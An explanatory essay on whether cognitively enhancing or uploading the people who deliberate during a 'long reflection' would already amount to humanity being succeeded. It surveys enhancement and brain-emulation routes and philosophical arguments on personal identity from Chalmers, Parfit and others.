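# Enhancing or uploading the people who decide whether humanity should have successors

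## What is the worry about enhancing the people who decide?

The long reflection is a proposed period, after humanity has brought the gravest dangers under control, in which people would work out what is valuable before taking any irreversible step. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill popularized the idea. Both are leading figures in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find out how to do the most good. One such irreversible step might be succession, in which other beings, either artificial or descended from humans, replace humanity and control the future.

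Some writers who favour the long reflection also suggest that the deliberators (the people or beings whose reasoning produces the verdict) might first become cleverer through technology. The worry is that if this changes them deeply enough, humanity may have given way to successors before anyone has decided whether it should.

### What the long reflection is for

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) sets out a three-phase plan, which the forum post *What is existential security* quotes. Humanity first reaches a place of safety, where the risk of extinction or permanent ruin is low and stays low. It then reflects, and only after that sets about achieving its potential. The reflection aims for a final answer about which future would be best, but people need not finish it before acting. According to passages from the book collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), they need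 only be confident enough of the broad shape of their goal before each bold and possibly irreversible action. Meanwhile, they should keep as many options open as they can. Ord guesses that the reflection would take centuries or more, and he offers the Renaissance as a model, since ordinary life would carry on around the thinking.

MacAskill has suggested larger numbers. In a 2018 interview that MichaelA quotes, he imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. He compared this to a person who ought to think for at least a few minutes before choosing a career, since 10,000 years is a similarly small part of a future lasting billions of years. In another interview that year, he suggested a million years. These figures are best treated as rough. The recent essay *For A Deep Reflection* reports that Ord never intended an exact proposal, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, quoted in Aldred's *Long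 Reflection Reading List* (2024), doubts that the reflection would even be a distinct phase.

The usual example of a decision that should wait is whether to spread to the stars. Succession is a similar decision, because if humanity hands the future to other beings and comes to regret it, there may be no humans left with the power to take it back. MacAskill and Ord leave room for such questions. MacAskill speaks of "humanity, or post-humanity" lasting for billions of years. Ord goes further and considers deliberate extinction in an endnote on keeping options open. He would delay humanity's ability to choose it, or require a large supermajority, but he declines to rule it out for ever, because people might conceivably come to see that extinction was for the best. A process that allows people to consider extinction would also allow them to consider succession.

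### Why anyone wants better reasoners

The case for long reflection starts from past moral errors. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its summary of the MacAskill interview, cites Immanuel Kant, an early advocate of universal democracy who also believed that killing illegitimate children was acceptable and that some races had more moral worth than others. MacAskill himself cites Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but defended slavery. If such able thinkers could be so wrong, people today probably hold equally bad beliefs without knowing which ones.

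Small errors could also have serious consequences. MacAskill compares the moral theory that people should get what they want with the theory that they should have pleasant experiences. Today the two lead to much the same choices, because getting what they want usually improves people's experience. He thinks that once technology removes the practical limits, the best universe under one theory might be quite different from the best universe under the other.

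More time may not be enough to sort this out, for a reason the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *Transhumanist Values* (2003). Chimpanzees lack the brainpower to understand human philosophy or the complexities of human society, however long they have to try. Human brains may likewise limit which philosophical truths humans can discover. Bostrom suggested that philosophers may have failed to settle the big traditional questions because they are not smart enough. If he is right, people like those now alive could debate for ten thousand years and still be deadlocked.

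So it is natural to want cleverer debaters. MacAskill said in the 80,000 Hours interview that a higher IQ, other things being equal, seems "strictly good", and he said much the same of greater empirical knowledge and a better ability to empathise. He gave these as examples of improvements that nearly any moral view would endorse, so people could safely adopt them before they know which moral view is right.

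His best-known remark on the subject comes from *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview. He said that if there is some correct moral view, he would hope that extremely well-informed people with a vast amount of time, "and perhaps intellectually augmented people", would converge on it. If they didn't, he would grow more suspicious of the idea that there is a truth to find. He was unsure that there is one, and in the same interview he gave about even odds to the view that no moral claim is true. In his picture, the augmented people look for the answer, and their agreement or disagreement is also evidence about whether an answer exists.

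*A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2019), the other text that people cite, comes from a research centre at Oxford. It describes a civilisation that devotes itself to working out what is ultimately of value, "perhaps with the aid of improved cognitive ability". That wording could cover anything from better schooling to rebuilt brains. Both texts say "perhaps" and neither commits to radical changes in anyone, but they don't set a limit on the changes either.

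MacAskill says in the Future of Life Institute interview that it would be reckless to tell clever AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. He would have them supply arguments while the judgement stays with "us" or passes to artificial agents only gradually, perhaps over a very long time. But augmentation could bring about a similar transfer by turning the people who formally make the decision into something else.

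### Enhancement, posthumans and uploading

An enhancement is a change to the body or brain that raises a capacity, such as memory, lifespan or concentration. Bostrom gives vaccination as an everyday example, since it strengthens the immune system. An enhancement is moderate if it leaves the person near the present human range and radical if it takes them far beyond it. Unenhanced people have had no such change, either because they refused it or because they could not get it.

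A posthuman is a being with at least one central capacity far beyond what any present human can reach. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome basic biological limits, and Bostrom calls the beings they hope to become posthumans.

Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means running a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to think and behave as that brain did. This would work only if a mind is a kind of computation that a different machine could carry out. Bostrom points out that an upload could make back-up copies of itself and travel as data at the speed of light. It could live in a virtual world or operate a robot body in the physical world.

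Uploading is different from becoming posthuman. An upload might reason no better than the person whose brain it copies, and a posthuman might still have a biological body. How far any of these technologies could go is a separate question from what would happen if they worked.

### Stocker's objection

In August 2020, Felix Stocker objected to MacAskill's remark about augmented people in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. (He credits the remark to the 80,000 Hours interview, but it comes from the Future of Life Institute one.) He argued that whether humans should augment themselves must be one of the main questions of the long reflection. If people have to change their own humanity before they can start reflecting, they may already have made the best possible future unreachable. He thinks people might be able to repair the environmental damage of the Industrial Revolution, but doubts they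 could reverse transhumanism.

Stocker finds the same pattern in the length of the project. He asks why five hundred generations would give up their own interests for an answer that none of them will live to hear, and suggests that perhaps only people with enormously extended lives would see it through. But whether to extend lives that much is also one of the questions they were supposed to reflect on. Both cases are examples of his general complaint, which he also applies to political arrangements such as world government, that humanity cannot reach the long reflection without first settling much of what the reflection was meant to decide.

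Before the reflection begins, unaugmented people would have to decide whether to augment and which capacities to raise. Stocker does not spell out this consequence, which is awkward because their judgement seemed too poor for the larger question.

Greaves and colleagues discuss a related difficulty. It is rational to delay an irreversible decision when one expects to learn more soon. But if the delay spans generations, the later deciders may care about different things. Greaves and colleagues therefore ask when present people should defer to better-informed future ones, and how likely it is that future deciders will be people to whom we would now be happy to defer. Enhancement increases the difficulty, because the present generation would be helping to design the people to whom it defers.

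### The argument in steps

Stocker claims that augmentation might close off the best future. He does not claim that augmented people would already be humanity's successors. Adding that claim produces a stronger argument than his:

1. Humanity should decide whether to have successors only after good reflection.
2. Good reflection on that question needs better reasoners than present humans.
3. Making such reasoners changes people so much that they are no longer human, or no longer the same people.
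4. If the beings who then decide are no longer human, or no longer the people who began, they have already replaced humanity.
5. So humanity, by preparing to judge succession, brings succession about.

The idea that irreversible decisions should wait comes from Ord and MacAskill. The demand for better reasoners goes further than MacAskill does, since he only hopes that augmented people would help. Bostrom's suggestion that human understanding may have a cap gives that demand some support.

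Bostrom also gives some support to the claim about change, although he is a transhumanist. He writes that if a posthuman's way of being differs radically from a human's, we may doubt whether the posthuman could be the same person as the human it came from. He compares this to an old puzzle about heaven, in which souls are purified so thoroughly that sceptics wonder whether they are still the same people. His doubt covers only radical changes. He thinks a person could gain quite a lot of intelligence, memory and life expectancy without ceasing to exist.

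The "or" in the third premise joins two different possibilities, either of which is enough for the premise. A woman might grow cleverer by small steps until nobody would classify her as human, yet still remember her childhood and finish the book she was writing when the changes began. She would seem to be the same person, but perhaps not a human one. A treatment might instead wipe out a man's memories and character and leave an ordinary human being with a new personality. The result would plainly be human, but arguably somebody else.

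The conclusion leaves open whether succession would be bad. A reader who looks forward to posthumans can accept every step of the argument and still object that nobody chose them. Bostrom thinks we might well prefer future people to be posthuman if their lives would be more worthwhile than human ones. But he also says we ought to strongly resist a plan to painlessly kill the whole existing population and replace it with very similar new people.

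### Replacement, bias and exclusion

In one familiar scenario, a small group of uploaded geniuses votes to give the world to uploads. Someone who dislikes this scenario may have any of the following three complaints, which are easy to confuse because it raises them all.

- **Replacement.** The deciders are already successors, so there is nothing left to decide.
- **Bias.** The changes that made the deciders cleverer have also skewed their verdict.
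- **Exclusion.** Unenhanced people have no real part in the decision.

The numbered argument is only about replacement. Stocker comes close to the complaint about bias when he returns to Aristotle, who lived in a slave society and defended slavery. He suggests that the philosophers of the long reflection might be just as blind about whatever their own society had needed to exist. Enhanced deliberators would owe their position to enhancement, so they might be blind about it in the same way. Bias would also invalidate the test MacAskill had in mind, since agreement among augmented people is evidence of a moral truth only if the augmentation did not itself produce the agreement.

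To see that the complaints are separate, suppose a thousand islanders must vote on whether to leave their island to digital people, and they want to reason better first.

In one version, all thousand islanders upload themselves and shut down their old bodies. Everyone votes, and uploading has not biased anyone's judgement, so they reach the same result that careful flesh-and-blood islanders would have. But if an upload is not human, or is not the person whose brain it copies, software people had already taken over the island before the vote.

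In another version, all thousand take a pill that moderately improves memory. The pill also makes them a little fonder of novelty, which nobody notices, and this tips the result towards the software people. They all vote, and they remain human and themselves, so the only objection is that the pill biased the result.

Or suppose twelve islanders take a pill that improves memory and does nothing else, and only those twelve vote. They are as human as before and reach the same verdict the whole island would have reached, but the other 988 have still had no say in whether their kind continues.

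Solving one of these problems can leave the others in place. Giving everyone a vote would satisfy the 988, but the pill would still make people fond of novelty. A pill without that side effect would remove the bias, but the 988 would still have no vote. Bostrom wants everybody, ideally, to have the opportunity to become posthuman, and he thinks it would be worse if only a tiny elite had it. Wider access would help islanders who want the pill and cannot get it, but not those who refuse it and still expect a vote.

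## How could people be enhanced, merged with AI or uploaded?

### Drugs and brain stimulation

Real drugs do less than the islanders' imaginary memory pill. Stimulants such as modafinil and methylphenidate alter the chemical signals that control alertness and attention. Brain stimulation works from outside the head, usually with a weak electric current or magnetic pulses. Leaving aside attempts to change moral behaviour, the gains in healthy adults tend to be small and limited to some tasks, and a drug stops helping once the body has cleared it. These methods might help a tired committee get more done in an afternoon, but they would not make its members posthuman.

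These methods at least work quickly, and on people who are already adults. They may also help older people more than younger ones. A commenter under *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that slowing age-related mental decline is easier than raising anyone's intelligence. If so, drugs might help a long reflection mainly by keeping experienced thinkers in it for longer.

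### Choosing or editing genes

In embryo selection, a clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, reads their DNA and gives each one a score that predicts some trait. The parents then choose the embryo with the best score for the clinic to implant.

For a rough estimate of the possible effect on IQ, suppose that genetic differences account for half the variation in IQ across a population. About half of that genetic variation appears among full siblings, so the genetic part of IQ would have a standard deviation of roughly 7.5 points among one couple's embryos. The best of ten would be about one and a half standard deviations above the average, so choosing it with a perfect genetic score would raise the child's expected IQ by 11 or 12 points. Real scores are much less accurate, and one that captured a tenth of the genetic variation among siblings would raise it by between 3 and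 4 points.

Gene editing changes the DNA directly. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Intelligence is harder to edit for, because it depends on very many genetic variants, most of which have tiny effects.

Both methods are slow, because the embryo has to grow up. Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, argued in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023) that genetic engineering would take decades to matter, so it was worth pursuing only as a bet that advanced AI would arrive slowly. He also pointed out that much of the variation in human ability comes from early brain development. An adult's brain is already past that stage, so there is less left to improve.

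A twenty-year delay is long for someone trying to keep up with AI, but very short if the reflection lasts for centuries. Over centuries, people could also repeat the selection in each generation.

### Brain implants

A brain-computer interface records the activity of neurons and turns it into commands for a machine. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, uses a surgical robot to insert flexible electrodes into the brain. Software then interprets the signals associated with movement, so a paralysed person can move a cursor by trying to move a hand.

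Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) collects Neuralink's own figures. An able-bodied person using a mouse transmits about 8 to 10 bits per second, and several participants have reached that range with the company's brain implant. Some have typed up to 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements. The company had 21 participants at the end of January 2026. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that by November it had more than 30, and the American drug regulator had permitted a more advanced trial for a limited number of people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles.

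For someone who cannot move, this is a very large benefit. But it restores an ability that most people already have, and it doesn't make anyone better at reasoning. Shulman doubts that a faster connection would help much with reasoning, because he thinks people are limited by how fast they think rather than how fast they communicate. A helpful AI could understand people well enough through ordinary speech, and an AI that people did not trust should not have access to their brains. He does think implants might let the leaders of rival states verify that the others are telling the truth about a treaty.

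Nobody has a device that improves reasoning, but because surgery is quick, such a device could change an adult within months. *We have to Upgrade* suggested in 2023 that people might be able to augment their minds in about 15 years, with very large error bars. One commenter, who had begun a neuroscience doctorate to work on intelligence enhancement, had come to think that substantial enhancement was 50 to 75 years away. Another gave the 15-year estimate essentially zero probability because researchers could not even upgrade a chimpanzee.

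### Letting AI do most of the thinking

A person can also rely on AI for most of her reasoning without changing her brain. She might begin by asking it for objections to her arguments, then let it check the arguments, and later let it write them. An implant could make this more convenient.

Shulman's comment explains why this kind of merger may not last. He thought the available enhancements would let people keep up for at most a few weeks or months with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. AI research would keep improving the machines while human brains stayed much the same, so the human-AI combinations would become "basically AI systems".

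Suppose, using invented numbers, that a woman's brain does 80 units of reasoning a day and her AI initially does another 20. Her brain's output stays constant, while the AI's doubles every six months.

| Date | Her brain | Her AI | Her brain's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Three years later | 80 | 1,280 | about 6% |

After six years her share would be about a tenth of one per cent. She would be thinking as well as ever, and she would not have agreed at any point to let an AI take over.

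This does not prove that she has lost control. A company director may do very little of the company's work and still decide what it should do. *We have to Upgrade* describes a similar hope, in which humans become a kind of "amygdala" (a part of the brain involved in fear and other emotions) for a much larger artificial brain. The human part would supply the concerns and the artificial part would do most of the thinking. But the woman can overrule her AI sensibly only if she can tell when it has made a mistake, and if she does 6% of the reasoning, she can check very little of the rest.

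The example also depends on the AI getting better. If its output stayed at 20 units, her share would stay at 80%. Shulman had in mind a race, where anyone who limits their AI falls behind, but people in a long reflection might be able to agree to limit it.

### Whole brain emulation

Uploading changes the thinker most, because it replaces the whole brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as a brain, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail.

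A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentioned, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that it wasn't there. This difference is important for a long reflection because a model can write like a wise person without reasoning like one.

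To emulate a brain, researchers would first record the activity of its neurons while the animal or person is alive. They would then preserve the dead brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices, photograph the slices, and trace every neuron and connection to produce a wiring map called a connectome. Finally, they would build a computer model from the map and adjust it until its activity matched the recordings. The mapping destroys the brain, and whether the upload would be the same person is a separate question.

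Researchers have got much further with small animals than with large ones, according to figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring maps | Recordings of living neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about ten complete maps | about half the neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | under a million | images of the whole brain, with tracing under way | about 80% of the brain |
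| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete maps | tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex | about a million neurons |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | tiny areas in hospital patients |

Computing power is not the main obstacle. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran at 1/120th of real speed. But they had no map of human wiring, so they estimated the connections from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. The scan was far too coarse to show individual cells, and the model gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the connections it really has. Schons, who led the 2025 report, considers this the closest anyone has come to a true model of the human brain, but still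 calls it basic.

An upload that takes part in a long reflection would also have to learn. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo that draws heavily on the report, most existing models leave out the lasting changes in connections that let a brain form memories. Such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not remember an argument long enough to change its mind. Slightly wrong learning rules might be worse in one way, because the upload would seem normal at first. The memo compares the likely result to the effects of long-term drug use, where the person is recognisably similar but their learning, emotions and personality have changed.

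### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, claimed that it had uploaded a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company said its model had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections and controlled a virtual body. In the company's video, the virtual fly walked, groomed itself and looked for food.

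*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes how the system worked. When the virtual fly touched sugar, software activated the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. The model ran for 15 milliseconds, and the software then converted the activity of a few neurons that Eon had picked by hand into a command such as "walk forward" or "groom". Controllers that other researchers had already trained to walk and groom carried out the command in the virtual body. Almost any signal that triggered the right controller at the right time would have produced a similar video. A short script could have supplied those signals by making the fly groom when dusty, feed when near sugar and otherwise walk.

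Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, showed the problem with an experiment. Her team connected a model of a worm's wiring to a virtual fly body and trained it to walk by deep reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error. The virtual fly walked, even though its brain was modelled on a worm's. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* says that Eon used the same kind of training to join its brain and body, which differs from the account of hand-picked signals. On either account, fly-like walking is very weak evidence that anyone has copied a fly's mind. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report, told The Transmitter it was fair to say that this was not a "full blown copy of a fly". Carboncopies, an organisation within the brain emulation community, responded by asking for agreed standards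 of success.

More demonstrations appeared after researchers released a wiring map of a male fly that included its nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined several of them, including a virtual fly that appeared to play a video game about hitting blocks in time to music. Its creator had trained it on one track, and it failed on others. Mineault concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. A wiring map shows how many connections two neurons share, but not how strong each connection is, how long its signals take, or how each neuron responds to them.

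### When human uploading might arrive

Schons gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for the first emulation of a human brain, with an error of 20 to 50 years. He expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will probably have to combine data from many brains. A generic emulation would not help a particular philosopher who wanted to live long enough to finish the reflection.

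Neuroscientists in general are more cautious. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 of them. The median dates by which respondents saw an even chance of emulation were about 2045 for the roundworm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human. The median respondent also gave a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain would contain enough information for an emulation with the original's long-term memories, or 62% if researchers had recorded from its cells beforehand. The response rate was only 12% among memory specialists and 7% among other neuroscientists, so these numbers may not represent the field.

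*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report, suggests that models of animals with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade, which makes the worm estimate look surprisingly late. The two may differ partly because they define success differently. The survey asked about a digital brain whose behaviour nobody could distinguish from the original's, and no one has achieved that even for a worm.

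Advanced AI could speed up the development of uploading, but the 2026 memo estimates that it would still take at least about a year after AGI, because some steps cannot go much faster. Neurons need one to three months to mature in the laboratory before experiments on them can begin, and researchers would want to test the method on a mouse before destroying a human brain. The memo forecasts AGI within 20 years and probably within 10, so on its view AI would do much of the work of building the first uploads.

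Uploads would also be expensive. The memo puts the cost of running one at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, or roughly $175 million to $700 million a year, for speeds up to about five times that of a living brain. Prices would presumably fall over a reflection lasting centuries, but at close to these prices only a few people could take part as uploads.

### Augmenting people instead of building superintelligent AI

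Some people want to make humans much more intelligent because they think humans will otherwise lose control to AI. *We have to Upgrade* argues that AGI seems inevitable, that present humans would lose control soon after it arrived, and that AI systems are too alien for anyone to keep them caring about what humans care about. It adds that even if people kept control, they would not be wise enough to use such power well. It concludes that the outcome for humans can be good only if they become superintelligent too.

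A commenter under the post said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had also suggested enhancing human intelligence. The commenter thought the idea especially promising if AI development slowed down. Eon Systems said in 2026 that it wants brain emulation so that humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence. Schons first became interested in emulation because he hoped it would make AI share human values. He is now less certain that it would, because AI is developing so fast.

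Augmentation is appealing because an enhanced person starts with human concerns, whereas engineers have to find a way to give them to an AI. But *We have to Upgrade* itself estimated that humans would lose control in about six years and would need about 15 to be able to upgrade. The commenter who had left neuroscience thought that humanity needed around 20 years of delay, and that extra effort would do more to prolong the delay than to speed up enhancement research. If these estimates are right, augmentation can replace superintelligent AI only if people first stop or slow AI development.

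Shulman also warns that trying to avoid AGI through emulation could produce it, because researchers might understand pieces of the brain well enough to build a new kind of AI before they could copy any particular person. He thinks emulation is more promising as a project for early AGI to help with, and that other enhancements would be useful mainly if they helped people make better decisions at the start. The 2026 memo is more sceptical, arguing that emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than AI systems and would cost far more for the same amount of thinking.

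In Ord's plan, the long reflection begins after humanity has reached safety, so the people deliberating would not need to win this race. They could wait for the slow routes or decide against them.

### Which routes could go beyond the human range?

Drugs, brain stimulation and implants like today's could produce only moderate enhancement, and so could one round of embryo selection. Even with a perfect genetic score for choosing embryos, one round would raise an average child's IQ to about 112, which roughly one person in five already exceeds. Repeated selection over many generations, or editing very many genes at once, might eventually produce radical enhancement, though nobody knows how far either could go before it harmed other traits.

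Reliance on AI could produce radical abilities much sooner, but they would belong to the person and the AI together. If somebody switched off the AI, the woman in the example would return to 80 units. Uploading alone wouldn't make anyone more intelligent either. But an upload's operators could speed it up and alter it in ways that are impossible with a living brain, and Shulman thinks they could gradually turn such uploads into enormous superintelligent minds. If he is right, a mind that began as a particular adult's could become radically more intelligent through emulation, with no need to wait for new generations to grow up.

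## Does a person survive gradual enhancement or uploading?

If operators gradually turned a woman's upload into a superintelligent mind, that mind might remember her childhood and answer to her name without being her. Philosophers distinguish two senses of "the same". Identical twins are qualitatively the same because they are alike, but they are numerically two people. A hot-tempered man who grows calm over forty years is numerically one person, though his qualities have changed a great deal. Survival requires being the same person in the numerical sense. After a deliberator is enhanced or uploaded, the resulting person is either her or somebody else, and it may be very hard to tell which.

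### Three accounts and three cases

On a biological account, a person is a human animal and lasts as long as the animal stays alive. On a psychological account, a person lasts as long as there is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character. Some philosophers who hold this account accept any cause of that continuity, while others require that the same brain continue. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, thinks the stricter version is arguably the standard view of personal identity. Marya Schechtman and Anthony Rudd defend a narrative account, which adds that the person must be able to connect her experiences into a story of her own life.

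Suppose a historian is considering three procedures. The first is a drug that moderately improves her memory. In the second, tiny devices learn what each of her neurons does and take over from them one at a time. The third, scan-and-copy, destroys her brain while scanning it and uses the scan to create a whole brain emulation.

| Account | Memory drug | Neuron-by-neuron replacement | Scan-and-copy |
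|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | She survives | She survives if her body lives on, unless a living brain is essential | She dies |
| Psychological, any cause | She survives | She survives | She survives, if there is only one copy |
| Psychological, same brain | She survives | She survives, if the changing brain counts as one brain | She dies |
| Narrative | She survives, if the story is still hers | She survives, on the same condition | Unclear, since a copy would tell the same story |

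The drug looks harmless on every account, and it might even strengthen her psychological continuity by preserving more of her past. Memory aids are harder to judge on the narrative account. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider 2020) discusses lifelogs, which are wearable cameras that regularly take pictures to be edited later into a story of the wearer's life. If the device works out the story, the wearer may no longer be doing what the narrative account requires. Turner and Schneider leave this open. The same doubt would apply to a deliberator who let an AI explain her past decisions to her.

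The psychological and narrative verdicts on replacement and copying also depend on the assumption that the artificial parts would support consciousness. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues that they would if they did exactly what the neurons did. Otherwise, the person's consciousness would have to vanish when one tiny part was replaced, or fade while she kept sincerely reporting that everything looked and felt normal. He finds both very hard to believe, though even a conscious upload could be a different person from the original.

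### Replacing a brain one per cent at a time

Chalmers imagines surgeons who replace 1% of a man's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. After 100 months Dave has no biological brain left. The argument that he is still Dave has two premises:

1. Each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's Dave.
2. If that is true of every month, the Dave of month 100 is the original Dave.

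The second premise relies only on the logic of identity, since if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Anyone who rejects the first premise has to name a month in which Dave died. Chalmers can then divide that month's operation into smaller ones, until the critic has to say that replacing a single neuron killed Dave. Neurons die in everyone's brain, so we would then have to worry that ordinary neuron loss was killing us too.

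A critic can avoid naming the month in which Dave dies by saying that survival comes in degrees. On this view, January's Dave survives almost completely in February and hardly at all eight years later. Chalmers replies that the matter in our brains also changes over the years, and we don't usually conclude that we are slowly dying.

He also argues from consciousness. If Dave stays awake, replacing a few neurons will not interrupt his experience from one moment to the next. So Dave has a single stream of consciousness throughout, which means he remains the same person.

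Weir (2024) argues in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* that the first premise is weaker than it looks. He says he could probably survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive comparable head injuries, but it doesn't follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Chalmers's circuits, unlike Lego, function like neurons, but Weir says this helps only if functioning the same way is enough to preserve the person, which is what Chalmers was trying to prove.

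Weir also discusses an objection from Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider about the stream of consciousness. Even if there is experience at every moment, it might be Dave's experience in the early months and a new person's in the later ones. Calling it a single stream assumes that this has not happened.

These objections mean the argument will mostly persuade people who already think function matters more than living tissue, but the objections don't show that Dave dies.

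### Can it matter how fast the surgeons work?

Chalmers then speeds up the process. If Dave survives replacement over years, he should survive it over hours, then minutes, then seconds. It is hard to see why he would die if the surgeons did it all at once.

Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, use similar reasoning against people who trust gradual replacement but not copying. Replacing 1,000 neurons a second would take about 1,000 days, and any speed above which the patient died would be an arbitrary limit. Instant replacement would produce the same artificial brain as a scan could, except that the scanned version might be somewhere else. A limit on distance seems just as arbitrary as a limit on speed, so Wiley and Koene think we survive both procedures or neither.

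Weber answers that speed matters for ordinary objects. If a garage replaces the parts of a car over twenty years, the owner still has her old car, but if it scraps the car on Monday and builds the same model from new parts on Tuesday, she has a different one. His explanation is that a lasting object causes its own later states, and new parts need time to become part of that object.

He illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become established.

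| Parts replaced per unit of time | Established parts after ten units |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97 |
| 5 | 85 |
| 10 | 70 |

If somebody replaces all 100 parts at once, none of the parts is established and the old object doesn't affect what happens next. So two processes can end in the same physical state and still differ in whether anything lasted through them. Similarly, a forged banknote may be physically identical to a real one, but it is still a forgery because it didn't come from the mint.

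Weber admits that some speeds will be borderline, and that this is harder to accept for a person than for a car. He also has to assume that people persist in the way objects do, and someone who thinks survival can have any cause can reject that assumption. But he shows that it is reasonable to trust the slow method while fearing the fast one.

Chalmers regards gradual uploading as the safest kind and would hesitate before a destructive scan. But brain emulation researchers are working on destructive scanning, and nobody is close to replacing living neurons one by one, so the first uploads would probably come from the method philosophers trust less.

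### When the original is still there

Suppose a scan produces a digital emulation of Dave without harming him. Chalmers calls the man who was scanned BioDave and the emulation DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave lives, it is odd to think that he would have been Dave if the scan had killed BioDave. On this argument, destructive uploading kills the original person and leaves a digital twin.

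DigiDave and BioDave both have all of Dave's memories and plans, so both are continuous with him, but they are two people and cannot both be numerically identical to Dave. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics compares this to the roughly 1 in 200 early embryos that split into identical twins. Neither twin is numerically identical to the embryo they came from, because then each would also be identical to the other.

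One reply is that Dave survives as whoever continues him most closely. That would be BioDave if he is alive, and otherwise DigiDave. But then Dave's survival could depend on what a technician did to a different body in another room. Chalmers thinks optimists do better to say that Dave divides. He survives as both, in the sense of survival that matters, though he is identical to neither. (Whether both should then have a vote is a separate problem.)

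### Parfit's spectrum

The idea that survival might matter without identity comes from Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a range of operations. At one end, surgeons replace a few of your cells. At the other, they destroy you and build a copy of Greta Garbo, aged thirty, from new matter. In between, the more cells they replace, the less the resulting person is like you and the more like Garbo, in both body and mind.

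Garbo, at the far end, is plainly not you. But neighbouring operations differ by only a few cells, and it is hard to believe that so few cells determine whether you live or die. Parfit concluded that for the operations in the middle, there is no answer to whether the resulting person would be you, and that once we know how much of your body and mind would remain, we know everything there is to know. The question is like asking whether a club that has changed its name, rules and half its members is still the same club.

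The spectrum is a particular problem for radical enhancement, because enhancement alters the mind. Dave's mind did not change, since his circuits always did the same work as his neurons. Chalmers says it would be reasonable to think he had survived an overhaul of his whole cognitive system if it happened one component at a time and each stage was psychologically continuous with the one before. But surgeons could turn someone into Garbo slowly enough to meet that condition, so small steps alone can't guarantee that a deliberator is still the same person after a thousand upgrades.

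Parfit also argued that if this is all identity amounts to, identity is not what matters. Weir applies the argument to uploads. Suppose technicians copy your mind onto Computer 1 and you survive. If they had also copied it onto Computer 2, neither upload would be you, because neither would have a better claim than the other. But the second copy doesn't affect the first, so it would be absurd to dread the second copying as if it were death. What matters must therefore be psychological continuity, which is present in both cases. Parfit thought this continuity deserved only modest concern compared with what people usually feel about their own survival, and less as the psychological links weaken.

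### Weir's dilemma

Weir uses this to argue against transhumanism. Transhumanists usually say that becoming posthuman is desirable because it would let us escape death and live much better lives. That makes sense if personal survival matters a great deal. If Parfit is right, it matters that much only if identity is a deep further fact, something like having an indivisible soul. But transhumanists usually explain how someone could survive uploading by saying that a person is just a pattern of memories and dispositions. So their reason for becoming posthuman depends on a view of identity that contradicts their explanation of how we could survive uploading.

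They could keep the pattern view and deny Parfit's conclusion. The philosopher Ernest Sosa compares us to someone who loves cubes and learns that a cube is just a six-sided solid with square faces. He should start to value such solids, and he has no reason to stop valuing cubes. Weir thinks a better comparison is someone who values amethyst because he believes it magically prevents drunkenness. When he learns that it is ordinary violet quartz, he can reasonably lose interest.

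Another reply, from David Lewis, is that if a person is going to divide, two people share the body until the division, and both survive it. Parfit objected that if somebody then destroys one computer, one of those two people is dead, although someone psychologically continuous with him lives on. Lewis conceded that in such a case you can rationally want someone psychologically continuous with you to live on, but cannot rationally want that person to be you.

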